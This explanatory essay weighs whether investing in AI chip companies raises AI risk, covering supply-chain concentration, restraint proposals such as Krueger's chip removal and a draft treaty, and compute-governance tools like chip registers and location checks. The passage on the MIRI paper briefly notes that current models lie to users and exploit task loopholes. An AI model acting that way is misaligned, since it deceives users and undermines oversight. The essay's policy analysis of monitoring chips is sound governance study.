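# Investment in AI chips and its effect on AI risk

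## How AI chips are made and what investing in them means

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence systems. The best known are the graphics processors, or GPUs, of the American company Nvidia; Google designs a rival line, the TPU. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and AI developers need enormous amounts of it. A few companies, mostly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, design AI chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, had revenue of $46.72 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41 per cent more than a year earlier (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026).

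Many people who study AI, and some who build it, think advanced systems could do catastrophic harm. Developers might lose control of them, or people might use them to mount attacks, fight wars or gain extreme power. AI risk is the chance of harm on that scale. Advanced AI runs on AI chips, so people also disagree about whether investing in a chip company raises AI risk, lowers it or has no effect. Some want to restrain chip production, some would supply chips under supervision, some would sell them widely, and some think one investor's choice is too small to matter. Much of the disagreement depends on whether an investor's money reaches chip production and, if so, where.

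### From design software to the data centre

Nvidia designs the B300, one of the chips that AI companies were buying in 2025, but owns no chip factory. Its engineers lay out the circuit with electronic design automation software, which places billions of transistors and checks that the design will work. MacroPolo, a research group on the Chinese economy, counts the programs of two firms, Cadence and Synopsys, among the industry's chokepoints. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the three largest suppliers' share of the market for this software at 74 per cent. Nvidia has a stronger position in its own market, where it sells about 86 per cent of AI accelerators (another name for AI chips). AMD designs competing chips for sale, while Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres.

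To print the design, the manufacturer uses a lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto a coated silicon disc, called a wafer, one layer at a time. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. According to an older MacroPolo overview, one cost more than $150 million and took 18 months to build. Other tools deposit and etch the layers. Five firms sell about 70 per cent of all wafer-making equipment, and five sell about 90 per cent of the blank wafers.

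TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs), then fabricates the wafers. For today's leading AI chips, it uses processes known as the 3 to 5 nanometre generations. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's fabrication at this level. Each wafer yields several logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

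A logic die needs data delivered quickly, so chipmakers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another, beside it. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The B300 has 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200, and memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of that $30 billion increase, and by the end of 2025 it made up about two-thirds of component spending.

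Manufacturers join memory and logic in a separate step called advanced packaging, which begins about eight weeks before shipment. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the logic die and the memory stacks lie side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Firms such as ASE, Amkor and JCET lead chip packaging and testing overall, but TSMC has about a 90 per cent share of CoWoS-type packaging.

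The finished chips go into servers in data centres. The largest owners are hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Frontier labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable AI models, may own chips or rent them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). To add up fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

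The AI supply chain is less linear than its name implies. Google, for example, appears at three points because it designs chips, rents out data centres and trains frontier models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 13,000 public documents about the links between AI organisations and treats those links as a network with loops. Some of the loops are financial, which makes it harder to tell where an investor's money ends up.

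### How few companies there are

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's share of a market in per cent, squares it, and adds the squares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. United States competition agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Only three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For the last quarter of 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 57 per cent, Samsung 22 and Micron 21. The squares are 3,249, 484 and 441, which add up to 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms, here 2.4.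 Half a year later, in the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50 per cent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the rounded shares add to 101). The index had fallen to about 3,900, still far above the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

The table compares the steps. The HBM row uses Counterpoint Research's figures for the second quarter of 2026, and the fabrication row uses Epoch AI's estimate. The other shares come from Akimitsu and describe 2025 markets as of July 2026. Where a source gives only the leading company's share, the square of that share is a minimum for the index.

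| Step | Leading firms | Share of the market | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, among them Cadence and Synopsys | 74% together | 2,030 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia | 86% | at least 7,400 |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced wafer fabrication | TSMC | about 90% | at least 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18% | about 3,900 |
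| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | 8,100 |
| Cloud services | Three hyperscalers | 63% together | 1,410 |

How concentrated the industry looks depends a good deal on which market is measured. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 per cent of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9 per cent and the Chinese firm SMIC 5.4 per cent. Those figures cover contract-made chips of every kind, including those in televisions, so they understate TSMC's share of production on the processes that AI chips need. By contrast, use of frontier models is spread over a dozen developers, and Akimitsu calculates a concentration index of only about 1,150 for it from one platform's traffic.

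A high index shows how hard it would be to do without a supplier, but it does not prove that the supplier is abusing its position, since customers may simply prefer the best one. Akimitsu distinguishes two ways a concentrated input can hurt the companies that need it, through a higher price or through a loss of supply. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in its price raises the cost of the product by about θ per cent. HBM is two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, so a 10 per cent rise in its price adds nearly 7 per cent to the component bill. Gallium, a metal refined almost entirely by China, is such a tiny part of a chip's cost that its price hardly matters, but losing the supply would matter very much.

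### What the chips do once they are running

Developers use compute in three main ways. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the system performs well. Experiments come before training and use more compute than most people suppose, since researchers try ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that never reach the public. Inference means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

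Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three developers spent on the final training runs of released models with their total spending on research and development compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6 per cent of it went on final runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending in stock-market filings. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations performed than of the spending. Three companies are a small sample, but final runs took a minority of spending at all of them, even though their budgets differed more than twentyfold.

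Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's projections, that the company's 2025 spending was about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on serving users, a split of roughly 60 to 40. Spending on compute is growing fast. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026).

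The same chip can run experiments one day and a chatbot the next, and some newer training methods consist largely of running the model and scoring its output. Someone who pays for an extra chip therefore cannot know in advance how much of its use will go to research.

### Five things that people call chip investment

The most common way to invest in AI chips is to buy shares that already exist. An investor who buys $1,000 of Nvidia on the stock exchange, which is a secondary market, pays another investor, and Nvidia receives nothing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the lab filed to list on the stock exchange, shows the difference between new and existing shares on its cover. Anthropic is selling new shares, and existing holders are selling some of theirs in the same offering. The company writes that it "will not receive any proceeds" from the holders' shares. Anthropic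 buys compute and does not sell chips, but a chip maker's shares work in the same way. Buying existing shares can therefore affect chip production only indirectly, for instance through the share price.

By contrast, when investors buy new shares, whether in a start-up's funding round or a listed company's share issue, the company gets the cash. But it may still be years from producing a chip. In its first years, a young chip designer spends mostly on engineers and software, and when it is ready to order wafers, it will probably have to compete with other companies for capacity at TSMC.

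Capital spending, the money a manufacturer spends on factories and equipment, is the form of investment closest to production. TrendForce's *Foundry Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in August that TSMC and other Taiwanese foundries had raised theirs. Chip designers sometimes spend this way too. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) noted that AMD announced more than $10 billion for Taiwan's chip industry in May. Companies can fund this spending from profits instead of raising money from shareholders. TSMC's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$763 billion, more than half its revenue of NT$1,494 billion. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) forecasts that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron will generate about $300 billion of free cash flow from memory in 2026, which is the cash left after they have paid for plant and equipment.

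Customers can also pay in advance. With memory scarce, large buyers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV machines. A less direct form of support is the long-term supply agreement, in which the customer promises to buy for years ahead. This lowers the manufacturer's risk of building a factory it can't fill with orders. TechInsights finds that these agreements have become more common among large memory buyers.

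Governments also invest in chips through subsidies. Akimitsu argues that competition law cannot reach most of the concentrated steps in chip production, because the firms are abroad or state-controlled, and that this leaves governments with export controls and industrial policy. Unlike other investors, a government that subsidizes a domestic factory may be satisfied even if production only moves there from another country, which would make the world's chip supply safer without increasing it.

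These categories overlap. If a cloud company prepays a billion dollars and the memory maker spends it on a factory, the same billion appears twice, as a prepayment and as capital spending. Cen and colleagues describe a more complicated case, circular financing, in which one company invests in a second, the second in a third, and the third in the first. Adding up announcements of "AI investment" therefore overstates the amount invested, and nobody can tell from the total how much of it pays for machines.

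### From a dollar to a change in risk

Any claim that a given investment raises or lowers AI risk has to pass through four steps. Let *I* stand for the money invested, *M* for money that reaches chip production, *C* for the number of chips in H100-equivalents, *P* for progress in AI and *R* for AI risk. Then the effect of an extra dollar is a product:

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\Delta I} = \frac{\Delta M}{\Delta I} \times \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta M} \times \frac{\Delta P}{\Delta C} \times \frac{\Delta R}{\Delta P}$$

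The first factor is how much each dollar invested adds to spending on chip production, beyond what would have been spent anyway. The five kinds of investment differ in this respect. If, for illustration, a dollar of prepayment added 50 cents to spending on production and a dollar spent on existing shares added half a cent, the prepayment would have a hundred times the effect, all else equal, whether that effect raised or lowered AI risk.

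The next factor is how many extra chips each unit of that money produces. The average cost of a chip is a poor guide to this, because every chip needs logic, memory and packaging. In the simplest model, output is limited by whichever of the three runs out first, and money spent on the others adds no chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. A dollar spent on memory or packaging that year should therefore have yielded more extra chips than a dollar spent on logic.

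The third factor, extra AI progress per chip, can be measured as the number of days by which some capability arrives earlier. It depends on what the chip does. A chip running experiments at a frontier lab contributes directly, while one answering customers' questions contributes mainly through the revenue it earns. Many chips never reach such a lab. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that the leading labs' combined share of the world's AI compute is probably under half. Progress also comes from better methods, which reach the same capability with less compute.

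Because the factors are multiplied together, the whole effect is small if any one of them is near zero. Errors multiply too. If each of the first three factors could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction. The formula omits effects that do not come from a change in the number of chips, such as a shareholder's vote or what an investor who cares about AI risk does with the profits, so these have to be added separately.

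The last factor is the change in risk per unit of progress, and people dispute whether it is positive or negative. The first three factors are presumably zero or positive, so the fourth determines whether an investment that has any effect does harm or good. Some people think it is positive because faster progress leaves less time to make systems safe and to write rules for them. Anthropic leans towards this view. According to R&D World, it wrote in June 2026, while preparing a share sale to raise more capital, that the world would do well to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, though wanting that option is narrower than wanting fewer chips in general. Others think a slowdown could give the lead to less careful developers or a rival state. If methods kept improving while chips were scarce, a slowdown could also end in a sudden jump in capability once the chips arrived.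 The factor may not be a single number, since an extra chip could lower risk in a closely supervised data centre but raise it in the hands of a reckless developer.

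## The case that most chip investment raises AI risk

Some people think AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe, and for them the companies that supply its chips are part of the problem. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI progress depends on compute, so more compute brings any given capability sooner.
2. The sooner dangerous capabilities arrive, the less time people have to make AI safe, and the higher the risk.
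3. Most companies that design, make or equip AI chips add to the world's compute.
4. Investment helps those companies add more than they otherwise would.
5. Therefore most investment in chip companies raises AI risk, whatever the companies and their investors intend.

If the premises are all true, each step from investment to risk has some positive effect, though the total increase in risk may still be tiny. This holds whatever a chip was intended for, because a company that builds a processor for drug discovery can't easily stop the buyer from later renting it to a frontier lab. The claim is limited to "most" investment to allow for exceptions, such as a firm whose product mainly helps inspectors check what chips are doing.

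The first, third and fourth premises are largely matters of measurement, but the second needs an argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives one. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Such a system's behaviour emerges from automated training, and nobody can yet edit the trained system to give it a chosen goal. Developers also haven't solved easier problems, such as stopping current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. On this view, extra years are valuable because research on these problems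 is so immature.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that extra years would have helped so far. In an exchange reproduced in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos safe. Mythos is a 2026 Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan Tabarrok was criticizing, replied that it recommends scaling quickly until AI matches top human experts and pausing only then. If Larsen is right, extra time helps most just before AI reaches the dangerous threshold, and a chip that speeds up today's AI does less harm than the second premise suggests. AI chips last only a few years, but a factory that opens now could still be making them when AI is close to that threshold.

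### From Moore's law to the factories

The idea of restraining chips for safety is older than the present AI industry. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, Gwern Branwen (2012) asked whether governments could regulate chip factories to delay whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, which people worried would be dangerous. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which for decades made computing steadily cheaper.

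Brain emulation would need between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second, on the estimates Branwen used. A general AI that programmers designed from scratch might need far less if they found efficient methods. Slowing hardware progress would therefore make emulation less likely to come first, while slowing both hardware and software might only delay both technologies. So Branwen was concerned with which technology arrived first as well as when. AI designed by programmers has since turned out to need vast amounts of compute too, so the argument about chip factories applies to it more directly than Branwen had reason to expect.

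Most of the essay is about whether regulating chip manufacturing is feasible. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and TSMC was planning one at more than $26 billion. Twenty manufacturers could make chips on the old 130-nanometre process, but only five on the 20 to 22-nanometre one. Branwen argues that regulation would achieve its aim even if it pushed production into small, scattered plants, because economies of scale are so large that such plants would make chips more expensive and slow progress.

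In October 2011, floods in Thailand struck the hub of about a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing. Prices had been halving every year, but after the floods they doubled, which Branwen estimated was a setback of about two years. Prices did not catch up quickly. Branwen had predicted that a dollar would buy 79 gigabytes by August 2014, but it bought 33. The number of manufacturers was also shrinking to three at the time, so the floods probably don't explain the whole slowdown. They are still decent evidence that a concentrated hardware industry may not return to its old trend after losing capacity.

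Branwen thought only states could slow chip production, by withholding subsidies, regulating factories or imposing penalties, and argued that violence by small groups would fail. But Branwen did not argue in the essay that anyone should slow production, writing that this would take a very solid case, "a case I cannot make nor will make here".

### Krueger's proposal to remove the chips

In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger argued that most chip investment raises AI risk. Krueger reasons that because developers now improve AI by spending enormous sums on hardware, governments could stop progress by getting rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. The plan would go well beyond a moratorium on new data centres and shut down much of the work of the leading AI hardware companies, under an international commitment that countries could check.

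Governments would compensate the companies through buyouts and pay people to hand in chips that the authorities had lost track of, perhaps at well above the market price. They would also watch people who had worked in the industry, in case any tried to start again in secret. Krueger thinks an agreement between the United States and China might be enough to bring in other countries. Almost all the chip supply is already within reach of American policy. Feith (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026, while Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, will produce between 62,000 and 160,000.

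Shareholders who expect a government to buy them out at the market price have little reason to sell beforehand, and a generous chip buyback could encourage people to hoard chips. The terms of either policy would have to avoid rewarding the investment it is meant to end.

Krueger argues that removing chips takes less surveillance than policing their use, because governments would not have to check what everyone does with them. If chips stay and methods improve, dangerous AI gets cheaper to build every year, and governments have to watch more and more people to prevent it. If a disaster happens before governments act, they may panic and bomb data centres, perhaps starting a world war.

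Support for this comes from people who prefer to keep the chips and supervise them. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published a proposal called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When the online critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) attacked the plan's monitoring, one of the plan's authors replied that only a complete shutdown could seriously claim to raise fewer worries about surveillance.

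Even if chip production were shut down, governments would still have to find the existing chips. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent, mostly because big data centres use too much electricity to hide. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, enough for a large secret project. Those chips would eventually wear out, and there would be no factories to replace them.

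Krueger accepts that the plan gets weaker the longer governments wait, because chips accumulate and the knowledge of how to make them spreads. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if dangerous AI is only a few years away, it is already too late for production policy to matter. This is a stronger objection to limits on new factories than to Krueger's plan, which would also take away chips already in use. After a discussion with readers, the post's author conceded that controls on chip exports probably would matter.

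### The draft agreement's limits on chips

Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would not eliminate chips. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. The treaty measures computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and its rules for training depend on how many FLOPs a training run uses.

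| Computation in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and only with methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of older models, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

The ban would cover models that developers had already built, such as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

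A limit on training is worth little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers the chips. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. The number 16 follows from the thresholds. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training at 8-bit precision doubles the speed, and keeping the chips busy only half the time halves it again, so the two adjustments cancel. The time that 16 chips need to reach the lower threshold is then

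$$t = \frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 989 \times 10^{12}} \approx 632{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 7.3 \text{ days}$$

The same chips would have to run for two years to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A hobbyist could therefore do small experiments without asking anyone, but a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be too slow for a banned run.

Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Anyone who wanted to transfer chips would have to give 14 days' notice.

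The draft treaty's rules on production matter more for chip makers. Inspectors would follow every AI chip from the fabrication of its logic and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), through packaging and assembly, to a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chip-making equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, because a factory can supply a country for many years after that country leaves the treaty. The two governments could also cap the world's annual output at a level that replaced old chips and allowed "modest expansion". The draft bans research into faster or more efficient AI chips altogether. Investment in new factories or better chip designs would therefore fund what the treaty aims to limit.

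Controlling chips would not be enough, because methods also improve (researchers call this algorithmic progress). Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) over five years. A model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train would then take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, which is below the monitoring threshold, and 16 chips could train it in three days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient methods, and this ban is probably its hardest part to enforce.

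Krueger wants to destroy the chips, but the treaty's drafters would keep them because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors can track the hardware. They concede that without chips or factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build them, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. If tracking failed, they would ban new AI chips.

### Which companies the argument covers

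The argument clearly covers Nvidia, TSMC's advanced packaging lines and the makers of HBM, whose extra output goes mostly into AI data centres. Companies that make chips for phones and cars are harder to place. TSMC makes phone processors on some of the same processes as AI chips, but the finished products are easy to tell apart because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and special circuits for matrix multiplication. Under the draft treaty, member countries could trade phone chips freely with each other, and its technical body could exempt training for self-driving cars. The treaty's definition of an advanced chip also excludes chips made on processes older than 28 nanometres, which include many simple car chips.

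For now, phone chips add almost nothing to the compute available for training dangerous models. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest training run to date on scattered machines reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips. Plan A would consider limits on consumer hardware only if output seemed likely to reach about twice its present level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s.

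Phone companies affect AI chips indirectly, in two opposite ways. They compete with AI companies for wafers, but they also help pay for TSMC's factories and new processes, which AI companies then use. AI chips use only a small part of the world's advanced logic capacity, so other customers must have paid for most of it. The competition may matter more when wafers are scarce, but the funding probably matters more over a decade. I would therefore put a company like ASML, whose machines are used to make both phone and AI chips, closer to Nvidia than to a maker of car chips in its effect on AI risk.

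A company can also shift its focus to AI after someone has invested in it. Branwen's *'AI hardware' directory* lists Micron's 2025 announcement that it was leaving the consumer memory business to concentrate on AI. Someone who had bought Micron's shares as a bet on laptop memory then owned part of an AI supplier.

### What restraint would cost

Much of modern industry depends on the same factories, and a shortage in one part of the chip industry spreads quickly. In July 1993, an explosion at a Japanese chemical plant cut off most of the world's supply of a resin used in chip packages. Branwen quotes a dealer who saw the average spot price of memory rise from $39 to $89 a megabyte in four weeks, although manufacturers found substitutes for the resin within a week. Branwen also expected limits on factories to hurt buyers in poor countries and makers of cheap, low-power devices. Krueger replies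 that consumers would mainly give up AI, since phones and laptops have improved little in recent years. This reply addresses the loss of future improvements, but people also need to replace the phones they have. Krueger does not explain which of TSMC's lines would keep running.

A better reply is to propose restricting only the production steps that AI chips don't share with other products. AI chips already take nearly all of the world's HBM and advanced packaging, so a cap on those would barely affect phones and might even free production lines to make ordinary memory for them. This makes the objection, which is strong against closing factories, fairly weak against capping AI chips.

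The benefits people would forgo are harder to dismiss. Branwen writes, "Poverty kills, and any delay in economic growth also kills." The treaty's drafters reply that people could keep using existing models, and that research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. They accept that the world would lose whatever more capable general systems might have achieved.

Whether it is worth delaying advanced AI depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 200 million more deaths, or 2.5 per cent of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points, say from 10 per cent to 7. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 per cent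 should therefore reject the delay, unless they also count future generations, in which case a much smaller cut could justify it.

The calculation also assumes that very powerful AI is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, treats this as the main point of disagreement in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. Buterin would side with Plan A's critics if AI remains an ordinary technology and would be closer to Plan A if superintelligence is due by 2030, but he does not know which is true.

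The third objection is that limiting access to AI chips could concentrate power. Whoever decides who may have the chips controls something that every industry may come to need, and could use that control to entrench an authoritarian government permanently. Chips are also harder to regulate without surveillance than uranium, which supporters of limits often cite as a precedent. Uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and a government can control it without monitoring people who use electricity. Chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody has found a way to detect only the dangerous ones while keeping everyone else's work private.

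The technology investor and writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, considers Plan A well-intentioned but authoritarian in effect. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains how that could happen. Inspectors would be able to read what passes through the monitored chips, which is nearly everything in a world where people do most of their work with AI. The plan promises that AI companies will not store consumers' conversations, but the full promise covers at most 100,000 H100-equivalents, while up to 100 billion could run without it.

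Alexander, who worked on Plan A, replies that governments already regulate addictive medicines in much the same way, through registered factories, inspections and licensed buyers, and that this has not produced a police state. Alexander guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how strictly they are regulated. In January 2026 the US government had already told chip makers to check who their customers are, as part of a policy on selling chips to China, and few people complained. The comparison with medicines fits factories and warehouses better than it fits the monitoring of use, because nobody monitors patients' thoughts after they take a medicine.

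Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a fair reply to critics who compare the treaty with a world in which AI goes well. But the treaty would also concentrate a great deal of power. The United States and China would each hold a veto over the body that runs it, and they could switch off chips remotely if they could not verify what the chips were doing.

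The objection about government power applies only partly to Krueger's plan, because a government that has destroyed the chips can't use them to watch or threaten anyone. It does apply to a cap on production, because scarcity makes chips, and the power to allocate them, more valuable. It doesn't apply to an investor who declines to fund a chip factory, because that gives no government new power, although the objection about forgone benefits still applies.

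## The case for supplying chips under supervision

A government that wants to know who could build a dangerous AI system has to find the chips first, which is much easier when only a few companies make them. People who favour supervision therefore see the chip industry's concentration as an advantage. They would let companies keep making chips, provided governments know where the chips are and can act when someone misuses them. They think investors should judge a chip maker mainly by its terms of sale, and less by how much it sells.

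A simple model shows how much this asks of supervision. Suppose AI risk equals the number of chips times the average risk per chip. If the number of chips grows by a share *g* and supervision removes a share *v* of the average risk, the total falls only if

$$(1+g)(1-v) < 1$$

If risk is proportional to the number of chips, supervision has to remove more than half of the risk per chip to reduce total risk when that number doubles, and more than seven-eighths after three doublings. Total risk therefore rises if output keeps growing exponentially and supervision doesn't improve. A supporter can reply that risk isn't proportional, because most of it comes from a small number of chips in careless or hostile hands. If so, keeping chips away from those few buyers could matter more than any likely change in total output.

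### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of the case. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. They argue that four properties of compute make it suitable for compute governance, which means using the supply, location or operation of AI chips to oversee or limit AI development.

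Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a big data centre that uses a lot of power. It is also excludable because a supplier can refuse to sell someone chips, whereas it can't stop people from using a method they have read about.

Compute is also quantifiable, since anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed and memory. An inspector who finds 100,000 H100s knows roughly the largest model their owner could train in a given time. At 989 trillion operations per second each, with the chips doing useful work 40 per cent of the time, 90 days of training comes to

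$$10^{5} \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 3 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations}$$

The fourth property is that few firms make the chips. New suppliers can't enter the market quickly, so if the existing ones refuse a buyer, it has almost nowhere else to get chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI on the same four properties, along with the finished model:

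| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

These ratings are judgements, but the reasons behind them are mostly sound. Talent scores low on quantifiability because citation counts are a poor measure of what a researcher can do, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely a government may watch researchers. A trained model is hard to detect because it is a file that people can copy or steal, then run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Sastry and colleagues therefore think rules on how people use AI won't be enough and governments also need to oversee training.

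"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" describes three ways governments could use compute to govern AI. The first is visibility, or knowing who is developing advanced AI and how. Governments could estimate this from public information about data centres, require cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips. The second is allocation, or influencing who gets compute and for what, such as by giving more of it to defensive research or to countries that have little. The third is enforcement, or responding when someone breaks the rules. One proposal would require several parties to consent before a risky training run could start, and another would physically limit how many chips an owner can link together.

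Sastry and colleagues include changing the overall pace of AI progress among the methods of allocation, so supervision and restraint overlap. A government that can see and direct the chips could also decide to slow AI progress. They disagree among themselves about which measures would be desirable, and they warn that the same policy could be helpful or harmful depending on the details of its design. Their safeguards include leaving small-scale computing alone and using these controls only for risks that a government has to prevent in advance. They also concede that some narrow systems could be dangerous even though they need little compute. Supervising large data centres would do little about those systems.

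### Registers, inspections and location checks

A chip register works like a land register. The manufacturer records each chip's identity and first buyer, and each later owner reports when the chip moves, changes hands or wears out. Officials can then compare the number of chips shipped with the number owners report. If factories have shipped a million chips, data centres declare 970,000 and owners have scrapped 10,000, somebody has to explain the other 20,000. The comparison depends on an accurate count of chips shipped, which is easier to get when there are few factories.

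Inspectors can check the declarations by visiting large data centres, counting chips and comparing the site's power use with its records. For a register, they only have to confirm that the chips are there. To check compliance with a limit on training, like the one in the draft international agreement, they need evidence of what the chips are computing, and how much they can learn about that depends on their access.

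A location check can tell officials whether a chip has moved between inspections. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip can be at most

$$d = \frac{200{,}000 \times t}{2} \text{ kilometres}$$

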